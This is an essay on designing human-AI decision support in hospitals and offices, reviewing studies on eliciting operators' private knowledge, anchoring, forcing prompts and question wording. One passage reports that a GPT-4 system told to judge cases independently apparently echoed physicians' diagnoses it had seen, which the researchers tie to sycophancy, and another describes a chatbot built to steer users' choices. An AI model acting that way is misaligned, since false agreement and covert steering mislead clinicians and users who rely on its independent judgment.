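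If an adviser reads continuous vital signs or free text, almost no two cases will be identical. The analyst can instead match cases on the adviser's risk estimate alone, which tests whether operators add anything to this particular model. The emergency physicians passed this version too, choosing the right patient in 36 of 39 informative pairs. But an operator could also pass by making better use of a feature the model already has. In that case, the hospital should improve the model before interrupting anyone.

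The test's ability to detect what operators know depends much more on the number of informative pairs than on the number of cases. In another simulation with 150 informative pairs, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting operators who chose correctly 60% of the time. With 25 pairs, operators had to choose correctly about 75% of the time for the test to have the same chance.

In the earlier example of 1,000 low-risk patients, only about 11 pairs, or one in 44, would be informative. That could be enough, because nurses as perceptive as those in the example would be right in about ten of the 11. Detecting a weaker signal would take many thousands of patients.

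### Using judgment only where the model cannot tell cases apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, drop the requirement that cases look alike. They call a group of cases algorithmically indistinguishable if no model from a chosen set makes predictions that are more than weakly related to the outcome within the group. A model may place a patient in a high-risk group but cannot reliably identify which members of the group are ill.

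Their method divides past cases into such groups. Within each group, it fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the operator's judgment alone. It then applies the group's regression to any new case that falls in that group. If the operators' judgments are unrelated to outcomes in a group, the regression gives them a weight of zero. Where the two are related, Alur and colleagues prove that the method has a lower squared error than any model in the set, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome (apart from a small approximation error).

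Researchers tested the idea by having three radiologists and eight leading models from a public competition check 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models labelled the same 148 X-rays (29.6%) positive, and the radiologists correctly identified between 19% and 48% of those that were actually negative.

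This gain came with new errors. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 X-rays showed a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, making 41 errors in total, compared with 42 for the models. The other two radiologists made 51 and 41. A "no" from the first radiologist lowered the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%, but many doctors would treat a patient much the same way at either probability.

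These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information about the patient. They read the same image differently from the model, and a better model might learn to read it as they did. Alur and colleagues consider the result a lower bound on what radiologists can add, since one who could also examine the patient might add more. But the correct answers came from other radiologists, who may share the same reading habits.

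The same approach gave a mixed result for the patients with bleeding. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted these patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully subdivide. Physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within groups. But adding those decisions to the prediction reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not a significant improvement in the 724 patients set aside for testing.

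When few patients deteriorate, a prediction's average error is a poor measure of how useful nurses' doubts are. On the imagined ward, a nurse's doubt raises the estimate of a patient's risk from 2% to 11%, yet adding these doubts to the prediction would reduce its average squared error by only about 5%.

Alur and colleagues also considered using physicians' judgment in only one of the seven groups, where it seemed to help most, and admitting or discharging everyone else by rule. This policy would automate 86% of decisions. It would admit 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, whereas the physicians admitted 77.0% of them. But it would catch only 97.4% of the patients who did need admission, which is below the guideline minimum of 99%. The researchers compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so the policies that looked best may do worse on new patients.

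### When the judgment changes the outcome

Many judgments lead to actions that affect the outcome, unlike a physician's opinion of an X-ray, which cannot change whether the lung has collapsed. *Discretion in the Loop* adapts the test to this harder situation. At Georgia State University, staff who advised students recorded what they did at each meeting, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as correcting a timetable. The study used these actions in place of the operator's judgment and tested whether, among students with similar administrative records, each action was related to a high grade average that term or to enrolment in the next.

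Five actions were significantly related to one of these outcomes, with p-values between 0.040 and 0.050 after correction for multiple tests. They made up 67% of all staff actions, and the study describes that share as potentially based on expert knowledge of the student. This count is generous because it includes every use of those five actions, even routine ones.

Three of the five actions, including telling a student to make an appointment, were associated with lower grades. The staff's notes suggest that this advice was associated with lower grades because staff mostly gave it to students who had missed or failed to book meetings, rather than because it was harmful. The administrative data did not include that warning sign. Recommending a timetable was associated with enrolment in the next term, but students who ask about next term's timetable probably intend to return anyway.

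The study counts an action as expertly targeted only if it helped the student, staff chose it because of information outside the algorithm's data, and that information made the action more helpful. It proves that records of features, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish all three conditions, because different causes can produce identical records. The university had randomly assigned students to the advising programme, but not to particular actions within it. The notes support the idea that staff used information the algorithm lacked, but they cannot show that using it helped.

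The same difficulty arises on a hospital ward. A nurse's doubt can lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration, in which case the test may miss what she knew. It can also lead to a transfer that the study counts as a deterioration, in which case the test may overstate what she knew. A partial remedy is to choose an outcome that was already fixed when she voiced the doubt, such as whether a blood sample taken at that moment shows an infection.

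### Judgments the adviser has already influenced

The test works best on judgments that operators formed without seeing the adviser's output. If a nurse defers to a green score and records no concern, the test will find no private information, even if she suspected a problem.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) illustrates how much information can be lost this way. In one experiment, on detecting faked videos, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. People who could see the AI's predictions reached only about 30%. The analysis found that they relied on the predictions without drawing on the other signals in front of them.

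Deference can also produce a false positive. If the adviser uses 40 features and the analyst matches cases on only nine, an operator who repeats the adviser's output will appear to have information that the nine don't capture. The analyst can prevent this by also matching on the adviser's output. Better still, the hospital can use judgments from before it installed the adviser, or from a trial period in which the adviser runs but nobody sees its output.

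### Knowledge that changes no decision

Even when operators know something the model does not, that knowledge may be useless if it never changes what anyone does. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) makes this its main objection to tests like those Alur and colleagues propose. If a ward moves patients to intensive care only when their estimated risk exceeds 30%, a doubt that raises the estimate from 2% to 11% does not change that decision. But if the ward orders an extra check whenever the estimate exceeds 5%, the same doubt triggers one.

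Shah and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call boundary regret: how much worse it is, given the operator's judgment, to keep the action the model alone would have chosen. They prove that its expected value equals the value of consulting the operator. A 5% threshold for the extra check means that the ward considers a missed deterioration 19 times as bad as a needless check. For every 1,000 low-risk patients, nurses voice doubts about 12 who will deteriorate and 98 who won't. If the checks catch all 12, the benefit, measured in needless checks, is

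12 × 19 − 98 = 130.

For the decision about intensive care, the benefit is zero.

Shah and colleagues then examined a chest X-ray model and five radiologists who looked for five conditions, and varied only how much each kind of error counted relative to the other. They focused on the tenth of cases in which a radiologist and the model disagreed most. When both errors counted equally, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value for the decision in 11.2% of these cases. When a false positive counted five times as much as a missed case, the figure was 97.4%. The radiologists had the same knowledge in both settings, but in the second the model recommended treatment only above a probability of five in six, and their opinions rarely moved a case across that threshold.

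The calculation assumes a fixed list of possible actions, but a designer can add a mild one that even a weak doubt would justify, such as repeating the observations in an hour.

### What each result implies for building a prompt

A positive result shows that operators know something useful, but they may already be acting on it. The emergency physicians used what they knew when they decided whom to admit, so a prompt might have added nothing. A designer can look for knowledge that operators hold back by collecting their private judgments for a few months, then comparing cases that have the same recorded features and the same final action by the operator. If the private judgments still predict outcomes among these cases, operators have information that their actions do not reflect, and a trial of a prompt is worthwhile.

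When the operators' extra information seems to come from one recurring fact, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, adding a field for it to the record is better than asking an open question about doubts. The model can then use that fact for every patient.

A positive result does not justify a prompt if no available action would change. The designer should either add an easy response to a doubt or not prompt the operators. If the result concerns actions that may have affected the outcome, as at Georgia State, it is too ambiguous to justify a prompt by itself, but it does justify reading the operators' notes and perhaps running a randomised trial.

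A negative result is a good reason not to build the prompt if the test used at least a hundred informative pairs and judgments that operators formed independently, though the test could still miss a weak signal or one confined to a few operators. A negative result from eight pairs, or from nurses who had already seen the green score, is almost no evidence of what they know, so the hospital should collect better records before deciding.

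## Decide whether to ask before or after showing the recommendation

Suppose the surgical ward has tested its nurses and found that they have information the model lacks. The ward still has to decide when to ask them. At present the nurse sees the green score before anyone learns what she thinks, but a designer could order the steps in at least four ways.

| Sequence | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Recommendation first | The nurse sees the score, then confirms or changes the schedule |
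| Judgment first | The nurse records how worried she is, then sees the score and may revise her answer |
| Independent comparison | The nurse and the system assess the patient separately, and a third step compares the results |
| Forced pause | The nurse must wait or answer a question before she can accept the score |

The order matters because of anchoring: people tend to stay close to the first estimate they see. If a nurse sees a green score first, she may start from "low risk" and adjust too little for the patient's poor colour. If she records her worry first, she may anchor on that instead and dismiss a correct score.

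### Seeing the recommendation first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two of these orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise them. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and added a red flag at 60% or above.

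A finding at 59% is about as likely to be real as one at 61%, so a large jump in diagnoses at the threshold suggests that radiologists were reacting to the flag. Those who saw the AI's output first reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. Real differences between the X-rays may explain some of the rise, but both groups saw the same X-rays, so the extra rise in the AI-first group is a fairly clear sign of anchoring.

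The anchoring barely changed overall accuracy, which was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the judgment-first group. The AI alone reached 94%. Seeing the output first helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong on findings that radiologists tend to agree about, the AI-first group was correct 62% of the time and the judgment-first group 66%. With so few radiologists, that gap could easily be chance. Judging first took no longer, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per image.

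Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a much larger effect among laypeople. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely each of three defendants was to be guilty. A fictitious AI system also assessed each defendant, and its assessment of the last one contradicted the statements. For that defendant, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

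### Whether the first judgment survives the advice

Wrong advice can still mislead people who judge first. In the Spanish experiment, the share of the judgment-first group with the right answer fell from 66% to 43% after they saw the AI's wrong assessment. In the AI-first group, 34% had the right answer at the same step, which was not significantly different. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 adopted the AI's verdict outright and 32 gave the right answer, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found almost no difference between the groups once they had seen the wrong advice.

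By contrast, after judging first, the veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

Forecasters in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fell in between. They made an initial forecast, saw advice, and then gave a final one. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own number and 1 means adopting the adviser's, they gave AI advice a weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on which of two AI systems supplied it. If a nurse who put a patient's risk at 20% gave a weight of 0.55 to a score of 2%, her revised estimate would be

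20% − 0.55 × (20% − 2%) = 10.1%.

Half her doubt would be gone, and a doctor who saw only the final figure would not know how worried she had been.

Expertise probably explains part of the contrast between the radiologists and the laypeople, but the interfaces also differed. A radiologist who did nothing kept their own diagnosis, whereas the last screen in the Spanish experiment asked people to confirm or modify the AI's verdict. A designer can't do much about the operator's expertise but can make the operator's own answer the starting point for any revision.

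Asking operators to judge before they see the recommendation also preserves their mistaken doubts. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people still give some weight to their initial assessment even when the AI is often more accurate. It also discusses a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

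Fogliato and colleagues found another drawback. When radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. On a ward, a doubt is most useful when it leads someone to check the patient, so the system should not rely on the nurse to request that check herself. It can store her first answer without letting later steps overwrite it, and request a check whenever that answer conflicts with the score. If she revises her answer, the doctor will see both versions.

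### A trial that compared clinicians' and AI's opinions

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which the AI compared the two opinions. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps.

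In one arm, 43 physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In the other arm, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The system could then summarize where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which arm they came from.

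| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's 90% figure for the AI alone seems to be the median. By either figure, the physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

The three-point gap between the two arms was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). They were also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case compared with 688. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became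 significant.

The 75% baseline is the average of the first answers in the judgment-first arm, given before those physicians saw the AI's opinion, and not the score of a separate group. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes whatever they would have gained from a second look at the case alone. The trial also had no arm without the comparison, so it cannot show how much the summary of disagreements contributed.

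Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were willing to revise. After they read the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. That is a good result for written cases, where the AI and the physician have the same facts. It is much weaker evidence that a nurse who has seen the patient would benefit from revising, because nobody in the trial had private information that the AI's opinion could lead them to disregard.

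### An AI opinion that was not independent

In the judgment-first arm, the AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, which were already in its input. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected it was not doing this. They checked 29 cases from each arm to see how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of a physician's diagnoses.

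The AI's list included all three in 3% of cases when it had not seen any physician's answers and in 48% when it had. Complete overlap on next steps rose from 24% to 52%. The sample was small, covered only two of the six patients, and was not part of the original plan, but a 45-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

This kind of agreement can mislead later readers. If the nurse types "I'm worried about sepsis" and the system then lists sepsis in its assessment, a doctor may think that two observers reached the same conclusion independently. A reassuring answer could likewise look better supported than it is. Everett and colleagues connect the shift with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

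The system doesn't need to depend on the model following the instruction, though a newer model might do so more reliably. It can complete and save its assessment before it receives anything from the nurse, and keep the result hidden until she has answered. A separate step can then compare the assessment with her answer. This takes no extra time for the nurse, and it gives the hospital the independent judgments it needs to test whether her doubts add information.

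### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Even when both opinions are independent, asking the operator to reconcile them may not be the best way to combine them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an alternative called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides between the two answers.

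The researchers simulated this procedure rather than running it live, using judgments that people had already made in ten datasets, on tasks that included skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and rearrest. They compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

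The gain came from how each method dealt with disagreements. The published rates work out roughly as follows for every 100 cases.

| Initial disagreement | Cases | Right after the person reconsiders | Right after a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 7 | 15 |
| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 10 | 6 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person restored eight more of the AI's correct answers but overruled four more correct objections. By this count, the tree is worth using if losing a correct objection is less than about twice as bad as losing a correct recommendation. The balance will also depend on whether the errors are missed cases or false alarms. Berger and colleagues found that the tree detected more true positives in every dataset, so it may still be a reasonable choice where missed cases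 are the main concern.

Some of the tree's advantage may come from using a second person, which it did in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The ordinary method used only one. A fairer comparison would also let a second person review disagreements after the first had seen the AI's advice.

The tree also needs people who are reasonably accurate on their own. If judgments are independent, people are right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the tree's accuracy is

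pa + p²(1 − a) + pa(1 − p).

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 86.8% of the time, less often than the AI alone. With people at 70%, the tree beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below about 84%. The real limit is probably lower, since people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

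On the ward, a second person who reads only the chart would probably overrule the nurse for the wrong reason, because they wouldn't see the man's colour or hear the one-word answers that worry her. Whoever decides between her and the score therefore has to go to the bedside. This problem didn't arise in the ten datasets, where everyone judged the same image, text or record.

### Forced pauses and questions

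Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Medicine used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before researchers applied the idea to AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

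The researchers compared ordinary displays, which showed the suggestion at once, with three forcing designs:

- The suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
- The participant made a decision first, then saw the suggestion and could update the decision.
- The participant waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI was wrong, people with an ordinary display chose the wrong ingredient it recommended 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with forcing. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People working without AI reached 49% on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

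Across all meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which was not a significant difference. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right.

People rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but neither difference was significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in accuracy or ratings, so a plain 30-second wait may have worked about as well as asking for a decision. But only the design that asked for a decision would leave a record of what the operator thought.

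All three designs held back the suggestion, so they are weak evidence for an interface that shows the nurse a green score and then asks whether she is sure, or asks her to check the assumptions behind the recommendation. She may already be anchored on the score by then.

Later tests have been less encouraging. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tried three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of the three reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking less. In an earlier experiment, *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and laypeople decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. They showed no racial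 bias when they decided without advice, but with recommendations from a biased algorithm, they called the police more often for African-American people. Their judgment was unbiased without the advice, and if forcing cannot recover that judgment, asking for it beforehand may be the only way to keep it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without a warning, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to type a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence that requiring a reply helps.

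In some cases a pause can't help operators recover their own correct judgment, because they never had one. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, let 69 physicians check an AI's reading of a chest X-ray by showing four confirmed examples of the suggested condition next to it. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time with or without the examples. Physicians who had no AI at all were right only 24% of the time on such X-rays. The images were hard, and more reflection would probably not have helped.

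Forcing may even do harm. *Who Does What?*, an overview of the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse. Need for cognition could explain some of the variation in forcing's effects, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats it as a reason to tailor support to the person. The evidence from the meal experiment is mixed, though. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people low in need for cognition find the right ingredient almost as much as it helped the others. Only people high in need for cognition also became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

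### Which order suits which task

The system should ask first when the operator can observe something the model cannot and can give a judgment in seconds, as on the surgical ward. To avoid interrupting each decision, nurses can rate their patients once at the start of a shift, as they did at the Mayo Clinic, and the system can hide its scores until they have finished. The system should lock each rating, calculate its own score without access to it, and respond to a disagreement with a small action, such as another set of observations.

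When all the relevant facts are in the file and the AI is clearly more accurate than its operators, showing the recommendation first is the better default. In the randomised trial, physicians who saw the recommendation first did at least as well, and their final diagnoses and next steps were better. Asking for a judgment beforehand would take time and strengthen the operator's attachment to an answer that is more likely to be wrong. A hospital that chooses this order should still collect unaided judgments on a sample of cases, because otherwise it can't tell if the AI's advantage disappears.

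Having the person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person to settle disagreements, suits work that can wait, such as screening images or assessing intelligence reports. It makes sense if the people and the AI are about equally accurate and the organisation can provide a second reader for between a fifth and a half of cases. The second reader should be one of the more skilled people, because in the simulations a weak one left people worse off than if they had simply taken the AI's advice.

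A forced pause is the weakest of the four options. It is worth trying when the recommendation has to come first, for instance when the system raises the alarm and the operator had no reason to form a view beforehand. Even then, a short delay before the recommended action appears is better supported than a compulsory question after it. In an emergency where 30 seconds matter, the system should show its recommendation at once and leave out the pause.

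## Word the question so that a doubt can be stated

If the surgical ward asks the nurse for her view before showing her the score, it still has to decide how to word the question. Suppose she has noticed the man's poor colour and one-word answers, and his wife has told her that he stopped taking his steroid tablets. Different questions would bring out different parts of what she knows.

| Form | Wording on the ward | Her likely answer |
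|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Low risk, next observations in four hours. Do you agree?" | "Yes" |
| Worry rating | "How worried are you about him, from 0 to 4?" | "3" |
| Checklist of signs | "Have you noticed a change in any of these: colour, alertness, restlessness, pain?" | Ticks colour and alertness |
| Missing information | "The score uses his pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood results. What might it not know?" | "He's stopped his steroids" |
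| Assumptions | "What is this four-hour schedule assuming about him?" | "That he's still on his usual tablets" |

The first and last questions only make sense once she has seen the recommendation, which may anchor her answers. "Do you agree?" is also the easiest to answer without thinking. A nurse who knows about the steroids but generally trusts the score may honestly click "yes" without reporting them.

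A worry rating takes a second or two and works even when the person giving it can't say what is wrong. But a doctor who reads "3" doesn't know what to look for, and the number may partly reflect a rising pulse that the score already includes.

### Ask for an adjustment instead of a new forecast

Asking what the system might not know has the strongest theory behind it. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, observe that people can improve an algorithm's predictions even when their own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's. They propose asking these people for a private information adjustment instead of the usual direct forecast of the outcome. This adjustment is how far the algorithm should move its forecast to allow for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use.

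Take a hospital that needs to know how long an operation will last. The algorithm forecasts F minutes from the type of operation and the patient's age and weight. The surgeon also knows about scarring from an earlier operation, which will change the time by K minutes. To give a direct forecast, the surgeon has to weigh up everything, including the facts that the algorithm has already used. People do this inconsistently, and might give a different total for the same patient on another day. Call the random error in handling the algorithm's facts e₁, and the random error in handling the private facts e₂. In a simplified version of the argument, the two answers are

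direct forecast = F + K + e₁ + e₂

adjustment = K + e₂.

The hospital already has F, so it can subtract F from the direct forecast. That leaves K + e₁ + e₂, which is the adjustment plus an extra error. If the hospital asks only for the adjustment, the surgeon doesn't have to do the part of the job that the algorithm does better.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that private facts typically change an operation's length by 20 minutes in either direction, and that the surgeon's typical random error is 20 minutes for e₁ and 10 minutes for e₂. (These are standard deviations, and the errors are independent.) The variance of K is then 20² = 400. If N is the variance of the random error in the surgeon's answer, and the hospital gives that answer the best possible weight, the variance that remains is

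400 × N ÷ (400 + N).

For the adjustment, N is 10² = 100, so the remaining variance is 80 and the typical error is about 9 minutes. For the direct forecast, N is 20² + 10² = 500, which leaves a variance of 222 and a typical error of about 15 minutes. Ignoring the surgeon would leave an error of 20 minutes. (All three figures leave out delays that nobody could have foreseen.)

The advantage depends on e₁. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that it disappears for perfectly consistent forecasters, grows with the random error people make in using public information, and shrinks with the error they make in using private information. Their controlled experiments with students and paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk supported these predictions. Experienced surgeons may be more consistent than either group, in which case they would gain less from the new question.

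Research on real operating schedules suggests that surgeons do have something to add. Joustra, Meester and van Ophem (2010) studied the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam, which planned operations mainly from surgeons' estimates of how long they would take. They concluded that statistical models could cut costs substantially, but the surgeons' estimates were a key variable in those models. The surgeons were forecasting the lengths directly, so their estimates probably included some error that asking for an adjustment instead would have avoided.

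People do not naturally separate their private information from the rest. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026) describes a habit called naïve advice weighting, in which people make their own forecast and then combine it with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's the same weight whether or not they know something it lacks. They therefore adjust the algorithm's forecast too little when they have valuable information and too much when they have none. In an online experiment on forecasting demand for 20 products, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

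Two further experiments tested remedies. Telling people which features the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined them. Steering people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information cut the error by 34%. The first remedy is easy for a hospital to adopt, since the screen only has to list the score's inputs. The nurse can answer without seeing the score, so this wording also works before the recommendation appears.

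On the ward, the question should offer descriptions to choose from instead of asking for a number. Few nurses could say that a risk should rise by nine percentage points, but most could say whether, given his observations, a patient seems "about as expected", "somewhat worse" or "much worse". The question should also cover information that the system has wrong. If the temperature on the chart belongs to the man in the next bed, a nurse who is asked only for missing facts may not think to mention the error.

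### Give vague unease some names

A nurse whose worry rests on a stopped prescription can answer that question easily. If it rests on how the patient looks, she may need help to find words, and researchers have collected the words that nurses use. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of adult patients on general wards. They extracted 170 terms for what had worried nurses, merged the synonyms into 37 signs and symptoms, and sorted these into ten indicators:

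- changes in breathing
- changes in circulation, such as colour, clamminess or coldness
- temperature, including shivering fits
- changes in mental state, such as confusion or lethargy
- agitation
- new or increasing pain
- a recovery that is not going as expected
- the patient saying that they feel unwell
- the nurse's own observation that the patient looks or behaves differently
- knowing that something is wrong without being able to say why

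For example, "porcelain pale", "dusky" and "ashen gray" all became changes in colour. On the surgical ward, "he doesn't look right" would become two signs that someone else can check: his colour has changed, and he talks less than he did.

A designer should not copy the whole list onto the screen. Some of the signs, such as a fast breathing rate or fever, may already be in the score. The list also records what made nurses worry, which is not the same as what predicts deterioration. A ward could start with the signs its model lacks, then drop those that prove just as common in patients who stay well.

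Many of the terms describe a change from what is normal for the patient. Byrne and colleagues analysed 22 articles to work out what nurses mean by worry, and they consider "knowing" the patient fundamental to it because it gives the nurse a baseline for noticing change. "Is he different from this afternoon?" is therefore probably a better question than "Does he look unwell?", since most people look unwell two days after bowel surgery. A nurse meeting him for the first time can't answer it, and the form should let her say so.

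Byrne and colleagues also found two vocabularies for worry in the literature. Words such as "intuition", "sense" and "knowing" refer to something hard to measure or define, while "judgement", "clinical concern" and "not normal" refer to assessment and the use of data. If a form uses only the second vocabulary, nurses may think that a worry they can't easily measure or define doesn't count.

The review by Douw and colleagues contains some evidence that this happens. Knowing without a reason appeared in 11 of the 13 studies that explored nurses' accounts of how they recognise deterioration, but in none of the five that analysed calls to hospital emergency teams. The nurses who called may all have had a sign they could name, the records of the calls may have had no place for anything else, or nurses with only a feeling may not have called.

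### Ask what a plan assumes

Questions about assumptions suit an adviser that proposes a multi-step plan. The most direct test of such questions comes from office work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks. For each task, everyone saw the same AI-written plan and a draft that followed it.

Three of the plans contained a planted error. The plan for a report on reviews of a productivity app included a step to emphasise the positives, although many of the reviews were complaints. A plan for summarising council minutes left out the follow-up actions that the task required, and a plan for a news summary included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered whatever prompt their group received, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting work with a planted error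 as over-reliance.

| Group | Participants | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | A button to proceed |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step and pick out the assumptions behind it from a list, or write one in |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | The assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was significant but fairly small (χ² = 10.25, p = 0.008, Cramér's V = 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). No other pair of groups differed significantly, so the experiment did not establish that asking about assumptions reduces over-reliance compared with asking nothing.

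Across all five tasks, the assumptions group was significantly better than the what-if group at spotting an error or recognising that there was none (p = 0.04), but again not significantly better than people with no prompt. The assumptions group was also more likely than people with no prompt to change their rating of the work (p = 0.03), though this difference was no longer significant after adjustment for the task and personal traits.

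A similar adjusted analysis of accuracy seems to contradict the main result. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with none and 58% with the what-if prompt, the exact reverse of the unadjusted order. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although people did worse on them. Both reversals would make sense if wrong answers were accidentally coded as right. The percentages would then be error rates, and the assumptions prompt would look much better than no prompt. Unless someone confirms this from the data, the experiment only supports the conclusion that the assumptions prompt did better than the what-if prompt.

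Using both prompts together brought no significant improvement over using either one or none. People found the combination more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt alone (p = 0.01), yet rated it more helpful than either prompt by itself. Ghosh and colleagues report that people also rated the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but not significantly so. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both prompts and no prompt, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the what-if prompt. Users' opinions were not entirely wrong, but a hospital that chose its prompt by satisfaction survey would probably have picked the combination.

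The multiple-choice format also gave the assumptions prompt an advantage that had little to do with assumptions. For the faulty step in the app report, one choice said that highlighting positives "maintains team confidence and that is most important", and another mentioned a balanced view of positives and negatives. Anyone who opened that step got a strong hint about the error, while people in the what-if group had to think of everything themselves. An open question such as "What is this plan assuming?" might do no better than the what-if prompt.

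A ward system could list its own assumptions for the nurse to reject. The four-hour schedule might come with three: the patient is taking his usual medicines, his latest blood results are still current, and he is as alert as he was this morning. She would only have to recognise that the first and third are false, which is easier than working out the assumptions herself. The list also needs a space for anything else, because the designers can't list an assumption they haven't noticed.

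Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment had all the information they needed in their files. The experiment therefore tested whether a prompt makes people read more carefully, and cannot show whether a prompt would bring out a fact that only the operator knows.

### When asking for reasons does harm

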